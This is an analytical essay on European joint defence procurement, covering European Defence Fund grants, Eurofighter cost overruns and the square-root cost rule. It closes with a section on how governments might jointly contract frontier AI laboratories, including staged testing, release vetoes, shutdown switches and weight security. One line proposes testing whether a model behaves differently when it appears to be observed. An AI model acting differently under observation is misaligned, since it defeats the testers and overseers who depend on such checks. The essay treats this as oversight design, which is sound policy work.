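The Commission checks whether submitted proposals are eligible. Independent experts help it judge their quality and screen them for ethical problems, according to the European Commission's *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025). The criteria include technical advantage over existing products, benefits for European industry and less dependence on suppliers outside the Union. A proposal can also gain from bringing small firms into new cross-border partnerships. The Commission cannot fund lethal autonomous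 weapons that strike people without meaningful human control.

A committee of member states votes on the awards before the Commission makes them. The Commission then negotiates a grant agreement with each consortium. For the 2025 call, it had received the proposals by October 2025 and announced the winners in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank* reports that the agreements are due before the end of 2026. A firm may therefore wait more than a year between applying and signing.

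### Who pays and who owns the results

The Commission can cover the full cost of research, studies and design, but usually pays much less for building a prototype.

| Activity | Normal maximum share of eligible costs |
|---|---|
| Research, studies and design | 100% |
| Prototypes | 20% |
| Testing, qualification and certification | 80% |

Development projects can receive more if they involve enough small or medium-sized firms, or if they belong to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which 26 member states run joint defence projects. These bonuses can add at most 35 percentage points, so the Commission can pay up to 55 per cent of a prototype's cost.

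Suppose a prototype costs €100 million. The consortium would normally receive €20 million. If it were a PESCO project and gave at least 15 per cent of the work by cost to medium-sized firms, it could receive another €20 million. Before winning the grant, it would have to show that governments or its own members would pay the remaining €60 million.

The consortium also needs documents from national authorities showing that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way, and the states must have agreed on common technical specifications. This prevents firms from using the Fund to build prototypes that no government has asked for, but an intention to buy is a much weaker commitment than an order. Even after signing an MoU for 620 aircraft, the Eurofighter states bought far fewer.

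The firms own what they develop, and the Union has no claim to products or patents from development grants. Under the OCCAR Convention, by contrast, the states that fund a programme own its prototypes and tooling. For research grants, governments receive a report on the results that their armed forces may use free of charge. If two or more states later hire the same firms to develop those results further, they can also use the results they need for that contract without paying royalties.

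Firms must notify the Commission before transferring ownership of their results outside the Union and the associated countries. If the transfer harms the Union's security interests, they have to repay the grant. But the Regulation leaves export licences to national governments, so a partner state can block the sale of a product developed with Union money, as Germany did with the Eurofighter.

### Eighteen partners and €18 million

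The European Commission received 410 proposals for the 2025 call and chose 57, or about one in seven. The Commission's *EU invests in 57 ambitious defence projects with €1 billion funding* gives an average of 18 participants from nine countries per project. Thirty-two development projects will share €675 million, and 25 research projects €332 million. The average project will receive just under €18 million, or about €1 million per participant.

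These consortia are far larger than the rules require. The technical work may partly explain their size, but the award criteria and funding bonuses also give firms reasons to add partners. Consortia in the earlier calls were almost as large, averaging 17 members according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *European support to the defence industry*. A coordinator with 17 partners could easily face the same problems as Eurofighter GmbH did with four owners, though a research project can usually tolerate a weak partner better than an aircraft programme can.

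The Fund has no rule of juste retour. Fiott (2026) counts 282 projects over five calls, of which French organisations coordinated 72, Greek ones 32 and German ones 21. Germany has by far the largest defence budget of the three, so leadership does not follow budget size. Thales of France took part in 105 projects and Leonardo in 75. These are project counts and do not measure how much money each country received. Bora reports that governments still compare what they gain, and that smaller states wanted the Commission to manage the Fund so that France would not dominate it.

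### Do the projects lead to equipment that states buy?

Nobody can yet judge how well the Fund's projects have worked. When the Commission evaluated the Fund in June 2025, no project had finished, and Fiott found no public data on how well individual projects were going. He argues that a project can be useful without producing a weapon, because firms also learn to work together and try out ideas. That is a fair argument for research, but two thirds of the money is for development, which should eventually produce something that governments' forces use.

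According to Research Professional News' *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays*, the European Court of Auditors found that the European Defence Fund's predecessor had delays, little planning for how anyone would use the research, and no long-term strategy. The current rules address part of this by requiring two interested governments before the Fund supports a prototype, but member states still set their budgets separately.

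Figures for joint buying also leave the Fund's effect unclear. In 2021 member states bought about 18 per cent of their defence equipment together, against a benchmark of 35 per cent. Since 2022 the European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation between member states, has not consistently reported the figure because governments supplied incomplete data. Even if the share has risen, the cause could be the war in Ukraine or other Union programmes rather than the Fund.

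Murgia and Marrone argue in *The European Defence Industry Programme* (2026) that the Fund has spread its money over too many small projects. Bora's explanation is that member states have different military priorities, so any work programme has to be a compromise. The Fund spends about €1 billion a year, while member states spent €418 billion on defence in 2025. Concentrating the money on a few projects would give the Commission more influence over each, but governments left without a project would have less reason to support the Fund.

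### Combining a grant with an agency

An EU grant can work alongside a contracting agency. Governments can appoint a contracting authority as project manager for a joint programme, and the Commission must then consult that authority on progress before making a payment. This allows the Commission to withhold money if the work is behind schedule. The Commission can also let another body administer a grant, although it must select the recipient itself. The European Defence Agency's *EU Commission, EDA Sign Financial Agreement* (2025) describes such an arrangement, including standard yearly agreements meant to speed up the process.

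OCCAR manages the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone funded with both Union and national money. The Union's contribution lowers the cost to the participating states, and OCCAR gives the industry a single customer. This arrangement also avoids the main weakness of a grant on its own, because the states that help pay for development expect to fly the aircraft.

Even with Union money, a difficult aircraft takes a long time to develop. *Building a common market for European defence* (Clapp, Höflmayr and Vambrie, 2025) said that no European-made drone was available in the Eurodrone's class, which flies at medium altitude for long periods. It attributed this gap to decades of low investment, industrial policy and reliance on the United States.

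Mixing EU and national money also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for how it is spent. The European Court of Auditors warns that it lacks a mandate to audit every body and instrument in European defence. National auditors can inspect their own states' OCCAR programmes, but several auditors may have to work together to account fully for a mixed programme.

### What the European Defence Industry Programme adds

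The European Defence Fund does not cover production, but the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) supports joint purchases and larger factories. Regulation 2025/2643, which created EDIP, entered into force on 30 December 2025, according to Gleiss Lutz's *EDIP takes force*.

The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) has €1.5 billion in grants for 2026 and 2027, including €300 million to support Ukraine's defence industry. A joint purchase can receive money only if at least three countries take part, two of them member states. EDIP can also fund large joint projects, such as defences against drones and missiles. Components from outside the Union and its partner countries may make up no more than 35 per cent of the total component cost.

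The sum is small for the purpose. The A400M contract alone was worth about €20 billion in 1998 money. EDIP can make a joint purchase somewhat cheaper, but governments must still pay for nearly all of it. Murgia and Marrone want the Union to spend most of the money on air and missile defence and no more than two other priorities.

EDIP also offers states a voluntary legal form for buying together, the Structure for European Armament Programme (SEAP). Defence Online reports that it should simplify joint procurement and could exempt equipment its members jointly own from value added tax. Ukraine can also take part, according to Mondaq's *EDIP Regulation*. A ready-made form could spare governments from negotiating another treaty like those behind OCCAR and GIGO, although they would still have to agree on the product, the work and the money.

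The tax exemption could matter to a defence ministry, because a 20 per cent tax on a €1 billion order would be €200 million. But most of that tax would have gone back to the national treasury, so the state as a whole would save much less than the ministry. The exemption mainly removes a reason for a ministry to prefer a different arrangement.

These programmes may soon change. The Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence and space from 2028 to 2034. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 01/2026* (2026) describes a related proposal to replace the Regulation that established the European Defence Fund with a new European Competitiveness Fund.

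### Control before the award and control at delivery

The Commission has the most power before it awards a grant. It can reject a consortium because of its owners, its ethics or the quality of its plan, and it usually has other proposals to choose from, whereas NETMA can hardly ask another company to upgrade the Eurofighter. Once the Commission has chosen a consortium, it depends on that consortium to do the work.

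| | European Defence Fund grant | Contract from NETMA or OCCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who forms the group of firms | The firms | Firms and governments together |
| Who owns the results | The firms | Under OCCAR, states own prototypes and tooling |
| Strongest control | Conditions before the award | Payment and acceptance of the product |
| Who takes delivery | Nobody | The customer states |

The Commission keeps some control during the project. For example, when it pays less than half the total cost, it can tie payments to milestones, much as NETMA does. But a consortium can meet every milestone and still produce something that no air force finds useful. A customer can compare the finished aircraft with its own requirements and refuse to accept it.

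Customers may hesitate to use their power to stop a project, as the A400M states did. The Commission should find it easier, since it has much less money in each project and no air force waiting for delivery.

The American defence research agency DARPA uses that freedom. Bora writes that DARPA's roughly 100 programme managers choose projects according to what they expect the armed forces to need, and can end those that miss their targets. A former director estimated that only 15 per cent of its projects succeed. The Commission lacks this discretion and tolerates less failure, because 27 governments watch how it spends their money.

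Grants are therefore better suited to early work, when several teams can try different ideas and a failed project costs relatively little. Governments that need a working product by a certain date still need a customer with the right to test and reject it.

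## What cooperation has cost in money and time

In 2011 the National Audit Office reported on what Britain, one of the partners, was paying for the Typhoon fighter. It compared the Ministry of Defence's 2010 cost forecast with the sums the ministry had first approved, in 1987 for development and in 1996 for production.

| | First approved | Forecast in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | £3.2 billion | £6.7 billion |
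| Production | £13.5 billion | £13.5 billion |
| Aircraft for Britain | 232 | 160 |
| Cost per aircraft, including development | £72 million | £126 million |

The aircraft's development cost more than doubled, and the cost per aircraft rose by 75 per cent. The increase per aircraft reflects Britain's order cuts as much as cooperation. Of the extra £54 million per aircraft, about £15 million came from the higher development cost and another £13 million from dividing that cost among fewer aircraft. The remaining £26 million came from production, because Britain expected to spend the same total on producing 72 fewer aircraft.

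### Where the extra £3.5 billion went

The auditors attributed £332 million of the £3.5 billion increase to changes the ministry chose to make as its military needs changed. About £1 billion was mainly capital charges, which the ministry's accounts add for money tied up in a project, and these grew because the aircraft was late. The other £2.2 billion was cash. The auditors attributed it to a combination of inefficient joint management and contracts, obligations to the partners, and difficult technology, which rigid work shares made harder to develop. They thought these causes were too closely linked to estimate the cost of each.

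The £2.2 billion overrun is therefore not the cost of cooperation. Some of it would have arisen in a national programme with the same technology. It also excludes any extra cost of cooperation that the ministry had expected, because the ministry approved a joint aircraft from the start and included that cost in the original budget.

The head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, illustrates how the causes overlap. *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) reports that the display's electronics followed British drawings, but firms in three places abroad made the subsystems and sent them back to Britain for assembly and testing. If a part failed because the technology was hard to make, the work shares made the failure slower and more expensive to fix.

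Consultants working for the auditors also compared the Typhoon's production cost, excluding development, with a trend based on the recorded costs of past aircraft. They found it was similar to that of comparable types. The auditors concluded that the ministry had approved production in 1996 on an unrealistically low estimate.

This is reassuring about production, but the result depends on which cost trend the auditors used. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, gives a growth rate of almost 6 per cent a year for the real cost of successive British combat aircraft and tanks. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite research that puts it at around 10 per cent for combat aircraft. If a fighter comes twenty years after its predecessor, the first rate makes it about three times as expensive, and the second almost seven times. The auditors did not name the aircraft in their comparison. They also left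 out development, where one would expect cooperation to cost the most.

The delay is easier to measure than the cost. The RAF was supposed to receive its first Typhoon in December 1998 but got it in June 2003, 54 months late. The auditors blamed 22 of those months on the joint arrangements. The ministry added the longest single delay, 20 months, to its plans in 1993, the year after Germany tried to replace the aircraft with a cheaper one.

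### The square-root rule

As a rule of thumb, defence economists estimate the cost of joint development by multiplying the cost of a national programme by the square root of the number of partners. Matthews and Al-Saadi call this a "back-of-an-envelope" formula and trace it to Delpeche, a French official who published it in 1976. Delpeche also thought the time needed would grow with the cube root of the number of partners.

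| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner's bill, with equal shares | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 141% | 71% | 126% |
| 3 | 173% | 58% | 144% |
| 4 | 200% | 50% | 159% |

Suppose one state could develop a fighter for £10 billion. Under the rule, four states developing it together would spend £20 billion, or £5 billion each. That is £10 billion more than a single national programme would cost, but each state still spends half what it would have spent alone.

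Britain and Germany each paid 33 per cent of the Eurofighter's development cost, Italy 21 per cent and Spain 13 per cent. If joint development cost twice as much as national development, Britain and Germany would each have paid 66 per cent of the cost of developing a fighter alone, Italy 42 per cent and Spain 26 per cent. Britain and Germany would have lost money by sharing only if joint development cost more than about three times as much as national development. A smaller partner could tolerate far more waste, which may help to explain why the partners accepted so much of it.

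### Testing the rule

The development cost estimates in the National Audit Office's 2001 report fit the rule well. For the Eurofighter, the rule predicts 200 per cent of the cost of a national programme, and the estimate was 196 per cent. For the Tornado, the rule predicts 173 per cent, and the estimate was 161 per cent.

But the national aircraft was never built, and officials may have known the rule when they estimated its cost. *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general used the rule in 1992 to calculate what the United States might save through joint programmes. If British officials used it in a similar way, the close fit would not be evidence for the rule.

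The literature also contains less independent evidence than it seems. Matthews and Al-Saadi write that a joint aircraft can cost up to 96 per cent more than a national one, but one of their sources is the same 2001 report, and the figure matches its Eurofighter estimate. They also cite Heuninckx, who puts the cost of juste retour at 33 to 100 per cent. That range resembles the rule's predictions for two to four partners, but juste retour is one of the reasons joint development costs more, so the two figures probably include much of the same extra cost.

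Researchers disagree about whether the rule has any empirical basis. Heuninckx calls it a reasonably good estimate and cites a 1980 study by Mark Lorell of RAND, the American research organisation. In 1995, Lorell and his colleague Julia Lowell wrote that the rule was popular but lacked any "basis in empirical analysis". Part of the disagreement may arise because they were describing a version in which the weapon's unit cost, rather than its development cost, rises with the square root. That version fits the Typhoon badly, since the aircraft's unit production cost was apparently normal.

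Heuninckx also writes that a state in a joint programme usually pays 70 to 75 per cent of what it would pay to develop the equipment alone. This agrees with the rule for two equal partners, but the rule gives a much lower figure for four. He cites critics of joint programmes who put the saving at only about 5 per cent once a state has paid to keep old equipment in service during the delays. He thinks this is misleading because national programmes are often just as late. Only the cost of the extra delay caused by cooperation should be counted against it, and nobody knows how long that delay is.

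The cube-root rule fits the evidence less well. Britain approved full development of the Typhoon in November 1987 and received its first aircraft almost 16 years later. By the rule, a national fighter would have taken less than ten years, so cooperation would have added nearly six years. The auditors attributed less than two years of delay directly to the joint arrangements, although the original timetable may already have allowed some extra time for them.

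A comparison with the Tornado does not support the rule either. The Tornado first flew five years after its consortium company was founded, and the Eurofighter eight years after its own. Under the rule, a fourth partner should have added only about 10 per cent to the time, but the Eurofighter took 60 per cent longer. The Eurofighter was also harder to control, and the Cold War ended during its development.

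In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) tested more systematically whether additional partners lengthen development. They found no evidence that they do, either in a regression on a limited sample or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They admit that the data were a problem, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Airbus also builds mostly for airlines, which do not demand a share of the work in return for their orders.

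More data will be hard to find. *International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform* (DeVore, 2014) covers the five combat aircraft projects on which European states had worked together. These are too few to isolate the effect of one more partner, because they began in different decades and used different technology.

### What longer production runs saved

The partners as a group should save money on a shared aircraft at the production stage. Heuninckx cites a French study in which making 1 per cent more of a weapon raises the total production cost by only 0.86 per cent. Two states that each want the same number would then pay 9 per cent less per unit by buying together, and three would pay 14 per cent less.

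The four Eurofighter states had contracts for 472 aircraft in 2011, including 160 for Britain. On the French figures, each aircraft should have cost about 14 per cent less than if Britain had built its 160 alone. If joint programmes achieve only half the normal economies of scale, as the National Audit Office's consultants estimated in 2001, Britain saved about 7 per cent, or roughly £1 billion on its £13.5 billion bill. This rough estimate suggests that most of Britain's saving, if any, came from sharing development.

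Some of the lost economies came from using four assembly lines. Workers get faster with practice, and Matthews and Al-Saadi cite an estimate by Hartley that the labour needed for each Typhoon falls by about 15 per cent whenever cumulative output doubles. A line that builds a quarter of the aircraft goes through two fewer doublings than a single line building all of them, so by the end of the run it would need about 38 per cent more hours per aircraft. This increase applies only to final assembly.

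### Comparing joint and national programmes

Weapons that one country develops alone are often late and expensive too. *Defence acquisition and procurement*, which draws mainly on British and American examples, explains that developers often have to invent the technology as they go. Auditors in many countries have found the same delays, overruns and missed performance targets.

Heuninckx compares joint programmes with national ones instead of with their original plans. Using older RAND research and British figures from the end of 2006, he finds that joint programmes are delayed little, if any, longer than national ones after launch, and do not exceed their budgets by much more. Technical complexity seems to matter more than the number of countries. Several large joint programmes in Britain were closer to budget than national ones.

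Heuninckx's British figures, though, date from a time when joint programmes looked fairly good, because the A400M's delays and overrun were not yet known. But the national record also got worse after 2006, with the cancelled Nimrod and the delayed aircraft carriers. Heuninckx had to estimate the Typhoon's cost because it was commercially secret.

A comparison of slippage also leaves out the time before a programme starts, and Heuninckx accepts that joint programmes often start late. If auditors measure delay only from when a ministry approves development, they exclude the roughly four years the Eurofighter partners spent on feasibility studies and requirements, even though the air forces had to wait through them.

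The French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen are the national fighters to compare with the Typhoon. The Rafale's overrun shows that national control is not enough to keep a fighter on budget. The overrun does not show whether France got better value from the Rafale than Britain got from the Typhoon, because each country compared its costs with its own forecast.

Prices are also hard to compare. The National Audit Office's report supports three very different prices for one Typhoon. Production cost £73 million per aircraft on the ministry's narrowest measure, or £126 million with development and capital charges. Expected lifetime spending, including fuel, crews and maintenance, comes to about £234 million for each of 160 aircraft. Comparing one fighter's production cost with another's cost with development and capital charges included would be almost useless to a buyer. A fair comparison would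 also have to allow for inflation, equipment and the number of aircraft built.

Hartley's broader criticism implies that Europe's national fighters were wasteful even if each was well managed, because they duplicated one another. In 2013 he counted eight competing types of combat aircraft across NATO and its European partners, among them the Typhoon, the Rafale and the Gripen. A single type would have needed only one development budget and would have had a production run of more than 2,500. He accepts that the states would probably have had to build it together, with the usual inefficiencies. An air force that depended on one type would also be in serious trouble if that type had a fault.

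### The aircraft nobody built

States are most likely to look for partners when a weapons project is too expensive or difficult to attempt alone, and such projects tend to be late and over budget whoever runs them. A simple comparison of joint and national programmes therefore makes cooperation look worse than it is. For example, a fighter developed by four countries may have a much worse record than a trainer aircraft developed by one, mainly because the fighter is harder to build.

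Cancellations probably bias the comparison in the same direction. Joint programmes are harder to cancel, so a list of completed aircraft will include some that would have been cancelled as national programmes. But partners that cannot agree may never start a programme, which keeps some of the worst joint projects off the list. Nobody knows how far these effects offset each other.

The national alternative also differs between partners. Britain could at least estimate the cost of developing its own fighter. Heuninckx calls national development "often impossible" for most European states, so a ratio like 196 per cent means little to them, and the useful comparison is with buying a foreign aircraft.

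Britain's estimate of what a national fighter would have cost was probably too low. The ministry underestimated the cost of the joint aircraft it did build, and no contractor had to honour the national estimate. If the auditors' ratio of 196 per cent compares a fairly realistic joint cost with an optimistic national one, it overstates how much cooperation added. If officials were equally optimistic about both costs, the ratio could still be about right.

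### Who could change course

The partners did get an aircraft that works. The auditors' consultants judged that the Typhoon compared well with other fighters in air defence, the role it was mainly designed for. It was less good at ground attack, and upgrades took years. In 2009–10 the RAF flew it 13 per cent less than it needed to, partly because spares under the joint contracts arrived late. The following year the RAF temporarily grounded five pilots who had not flown enough.

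No partner could redirect the programme alone. Germany got only a modest redesign in 1992, and Britain could upgrade its own fleet early but could not hurry its partners. Each state found it much easier to delay the others, by withholding money or consent, than to get them to do what it wanted.

Some of the trouble was domestic, and leaving the partnership would not have solved it. The official responsible for the Typhoon at the British ministry could not order the heads of training, equipment or logistics to act, because they had separate budgets and managers. The auditors found that even within Britain, no one was clearly in charge of the whole project.

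Programmes with a dominant partner can react faster to problems. Lorell and Lowell describe how an inexperienced Danish firm missed its cost and delivery targets for the F-16's engine gearbox. One of the American partners took over the work to keep the assembly lines on schedule. Eurofighter GmbH had no such power over its owners for most of its history. The programmes also differed in that the F-16's European buyers were helping to build an aircraft that American firms had already designed.

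## Contracting several frontier AI laboratories in the same way

Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed several ways for governments to develop advanced AI together, based on examples such as a physics laboratory, a satellite network and an aircraft maker. The proposals differ most in what would happen to the companies that now build the leading AI models. Under some proposals, governments would hire these companies. Under others, governments would compete with them or ban their most advanced work.

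### What the proposals would do with existing laboratories

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) gave companies the smallest role in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do almost any work a person can. Their plan would make a single, highly secure international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs (the long computations that produce a model) everywhere else. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds that the facility would hire researchers from around the world, but neither paper includes contracts with their employers. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether such a ban was politically feasible.

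European plans often take CERN as their model. European governments fund this particle physics laboratory together because most of them could not afford to build its accelerators alone. In July 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose an AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way (TNW, 2024). *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a blueprint for a new institution that would give leading researchers computing power and freedom to choose their methods. Pataki and Reddel put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion. Chatham House describes a more modest version, which would arrange for researchers to access the laboratories' own models and compare their safety and reliability.

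Other proposals come from people who worry about depending on American and Chinese AI. Public AI (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", an international frontier laboratory with public and private backing. A co-author wrote in Gulf Times that Airbus began because Europe's aviation firms were too fragmented to compete with Boeing. In this comparison the leading American laboratories correspond to Boeing, so they would be the new laboratory's competitors, not its contractors.

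*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with AI expertise but too little money and computing power to keep up alone. The partners would do the expensive early training together at a few sites, and their national firms would adapt the shared model for particular uses. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs and commit their public bodies to buying the results. It leaves open whether a new company or a consortium should do the work.

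Two proposals would give contracts to existing laboratories. Both come from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks at the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat's members owned the network, an American company managed it for them, and other firms competed to build the satellites. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, includes a draft treaty. Under the treaty, an international organisation would contract "one or more companies", for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

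In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) prefers the F-35 fighter program as a model. One private company would lead the work, with subcontractors from several allied countries. The American government would make the decisions and consult its allies.

None of these proposals appears to involve an agency contracting with a company that rival frontier laboratories jointly own. Forethought's proposal comes closest to this arrangement in its treaty and agency, and Belfield's comes closest in how it divides work between firms.

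The European Union has partly done this. In February 2026 it launched a competition to train a large European model, offering the winner support mainly in the form of computing power, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports. But the competition was for European developers, so nobody had to persuade the leading American laboratories to work together.

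### A treaty, an agency and a jointly owned company

Forethought's draft has nine founding states: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Suppose they sign a treaty creating an agency that can make contracts in its own name. Three rival laboratories, perhaps the three that Forethought mentions, set up a company and each own a third of it. The agency then contracts with the company for one advanced model. The laboratories keep selling their own models to other customers, much as BAE Systems and Airbus sell other aircraft.

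They could divide the work like this:

| | Main task |
|---|---|
| Laboratory A | Leads pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data |
| Laboratory B | Leads post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests |
| Laboratory C | Builds the tools for testing and monitoring the model, and runs it for the member governments |
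| The joint company's own staff | Design the whole system and approve every change to it |
| National AI institutes | Test the model independently for the agency |

The agency would pay in stages and could refuse the work at each stage. Belfield suggests similar checks for government regulators, including a risk assessment before training and independent tests before release.

| Stage | What the company submits | When the agency refuses |
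|---|---|---|
| Before training | Risk assessment and security plan | The computing site fails an inspection |
| During training | Test results at agreed points | The model has a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not cover |
| Before governments use it | The model itself, for testing | The national institutes cannot reproduce the company's results |
| Before wider release | Evidence that the safeguards work | Testers can get around them |

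If the states copied the Eurofighter's rule for upgrades, any one of them could veto a release. Forethought's draft instead requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding states. Votes depend on equity, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of it, so it could block a release alone. Any four of the other founders could also block a release together, because only five of the nine would remain and the rule requires six. Every founder would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, so one small state might be able to stop a model even though it could not veto the model's release.

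Like Eurofighter GmbH, the joint company would have trouble penalising subcontractors that are also its owners. How well the rest of the design would work depends largely on how similar an AI model is to an aircraft.

### Specifying a model before it exists

An air force can specify a fighter's range, speed and payload before anyone designs it. Writing such a list for a frontier model is much harder. Belfield expects performance to keep improving as developers use more computing power and data, but he notes that governments often find out what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it.

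The EU competition shows how hard it is to specify a model in advance. The European Commission asked for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but a parameter count describes a model's size and not what it can do. The Commission also wanted the model to outperform the state of the art, which keeps advancing while the winner builds the model.

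AI systems' scores on a test can rise very quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The best frontier model then scored about 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If an agency had proposed 30 per cent as an ambitious target in March, a laboratory would have reached it by July, before the states had finished negotiating the contract.

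A model can also be too capable. An air force is pleased if a fighter flies further than its specification requires, but the agency may not be able to release a model that turns out to be far better than expected at breaking into computer systems. The contract would therefore need upper limits as well as minimum requirements, and a rule about who pays when the company delivers a model that nobody can safely use.

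The agency could specify some things well in advance, such as the tests a model must pass, the security of the site and the records the company must keep. It could pay a fixed price for predictable work like building a data centre, and reimburse the cost of research. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that their facility first use designs that researchers can prove safe to match the performance of existing models, and only then move on to more capable ones. An agency could put the first step in a contract, because it would already know what performance to ask for. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for such designs.

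### Dividing the training and the tests

Factories in different countries can build the wings and fuselage of a Eurofighter separately because engineers have agreed where the parts join. Pre-training cannot be divided this way because it produces a single set of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Thousands of chips process different pieces of data, combine their results to update the weights, and then repeat the process. A laboratory therefore cannot train a quarter of the model separately and have it joined to the rest later. Pre-training is more like the Eurofighter's flight control software, which the partners split four ways and could not put together.

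States can spread the computers over several countries and link them. Belfield expects this to cost more, weaken security and make the work harder to monitor. Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, but they too want fewer main sites than member states, partly because concentrating computing power still has an advantage.

One laboratory would probably have to lead pre-training, and the others might refuse to work under it, as Airbus and Dassault refused to give way to each other. But developers train new models far more often than air forces order new fighters, so the three laboratories could take turns leading without waiting decades between turns. The first to lead might learn so much that the others never catch up.

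Strict juste retour would be almost impossible. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027, and they note that in practice the chips have to be American. A European state that paid for a fifth of the cluster could host some of the machines, but much of its money would go to the United States. Intelsat's rule would suit AI better. Members' firms received contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

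Safety testing is much easier to divide. One institute could test whether the model helps with cyber attacks, another whether it helps someone make a biological weapon, and a third whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. The institutes can work at the same time and do not have to combine their results into one product. They could also check one another, provided each ran its own tests, as with aircraft.

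Governments could start with a contract for testing alone. The laboratories would keep training their own models, and the agency would pay for access, equipment and staff time. This would resemble the CERN that Chatham House describes, and it would avoid most of the arguments about who leads. But it would give the governments much less control, because they would be examining models they had not ordered and might have no power to reject.

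### Governments as one customer among many

The leading AI laboratories have far more customers than Eurofighter GmbH and earn far more from them. Unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic in July. Neither figure is audited, but if both are roughly right, each laboratory takes in about seven times what OCCAR spends on all its programmes.

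A customer of OCCAR's size would have little leverage over a laboratory by withholding a payment. If the agency demanded six months of extra tests, the laboratory might put its best engineers on its commercial models instead. The agency would still be paying for the joint model, but the laboratory's most capable model might be one of its commercial ones.

Governments could become much larger customers. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Brookings wants them to commit a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications and defence, so that suppliers can borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus could. One per cent of that €2 trillion would be €20 billion a year, or about a third of the revenue reported for either laboratory. Orders of that size would matter to a supplier, but most public spending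 already pays for things that AI cannot replace, and dozens of ministries would have to agree on what to buy.

States also have powers that ordinary customers lack. Forethought's draft would bar the organisation's members from training models with more than 10²⁷ operations without its permission. Belfield suggests that governments could require companies to accept oversight before buying large numbers of advanced chips. If member states banned the largest training runs outside the joint project, their agency would become the only lawful customer for the most capable models, at least within their borders. The agency would also depend on a single supplier, as OCCAR did with the A400M, which would give the laboratories some bargaining power.

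The governments would still want the laboratories' willing cooperation. Belfield thinks nationalising them would cost trillions of dollars or start a long legal fight, and that the laboratories would expect to profit from a partnership. Forethought proposes that governments attract them by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than they could otherwise carry out. That would be extremely expensive. According to Brookings, five American technology companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. By comparison, the public contribution to the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" is up to €10 billion.

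### Keeping weights and know-how in place

An inspector can check that a state's tooling and prototypes are still in the factory, but could learn much less from finding a model's weights still in place, because a thief can copy them without removing the original. The thief then has the whole product without having paid for the training.

Belfield uses RAND's scale of five security levels. When he wrote, no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state requires level four or five. At those levels, staff might have to work in sealed rooms without their own phones, accept checks on their finances and families, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Some government sites admit only citizens, which would be awkward for a company with owners and engineers from several countries. Belfield proposes putting all the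 computers in the United States under American guard. That may well be the safest choice, but it would leave the allies with little physical control over a project they were helping to pay for.

Forethought proposes spreading control more widely. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding state a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Encryption would protect stored copies best, because a model normally has to be decrypted on the chips that run it, and someone who controlled those machines might still copy it. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader doubted that a multinational project could keep the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea.

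Keeping know-how inside the project would be even harder. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets, because a patent would reveal how their methods work. An engineer who spends six months on the joint model will remember much of what a rival laboratory does. The lead laboratory could hand over the finished weights without explaining how it produced them. But then the joint company could not correct the training on its own, and the other owners would have paid for a model they did not know how to build.

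The work of securing physical sites is easier to share. Each state could guard the data centres on its own territory to a common standard and let its partners inspect them. Governments already do this kind of work for military bases, and they could do it without exchanging training methods. The standard would have to be the same everywhere, since a thief needs only one complete copy of a model.

### Most of the laboratories are in two countries

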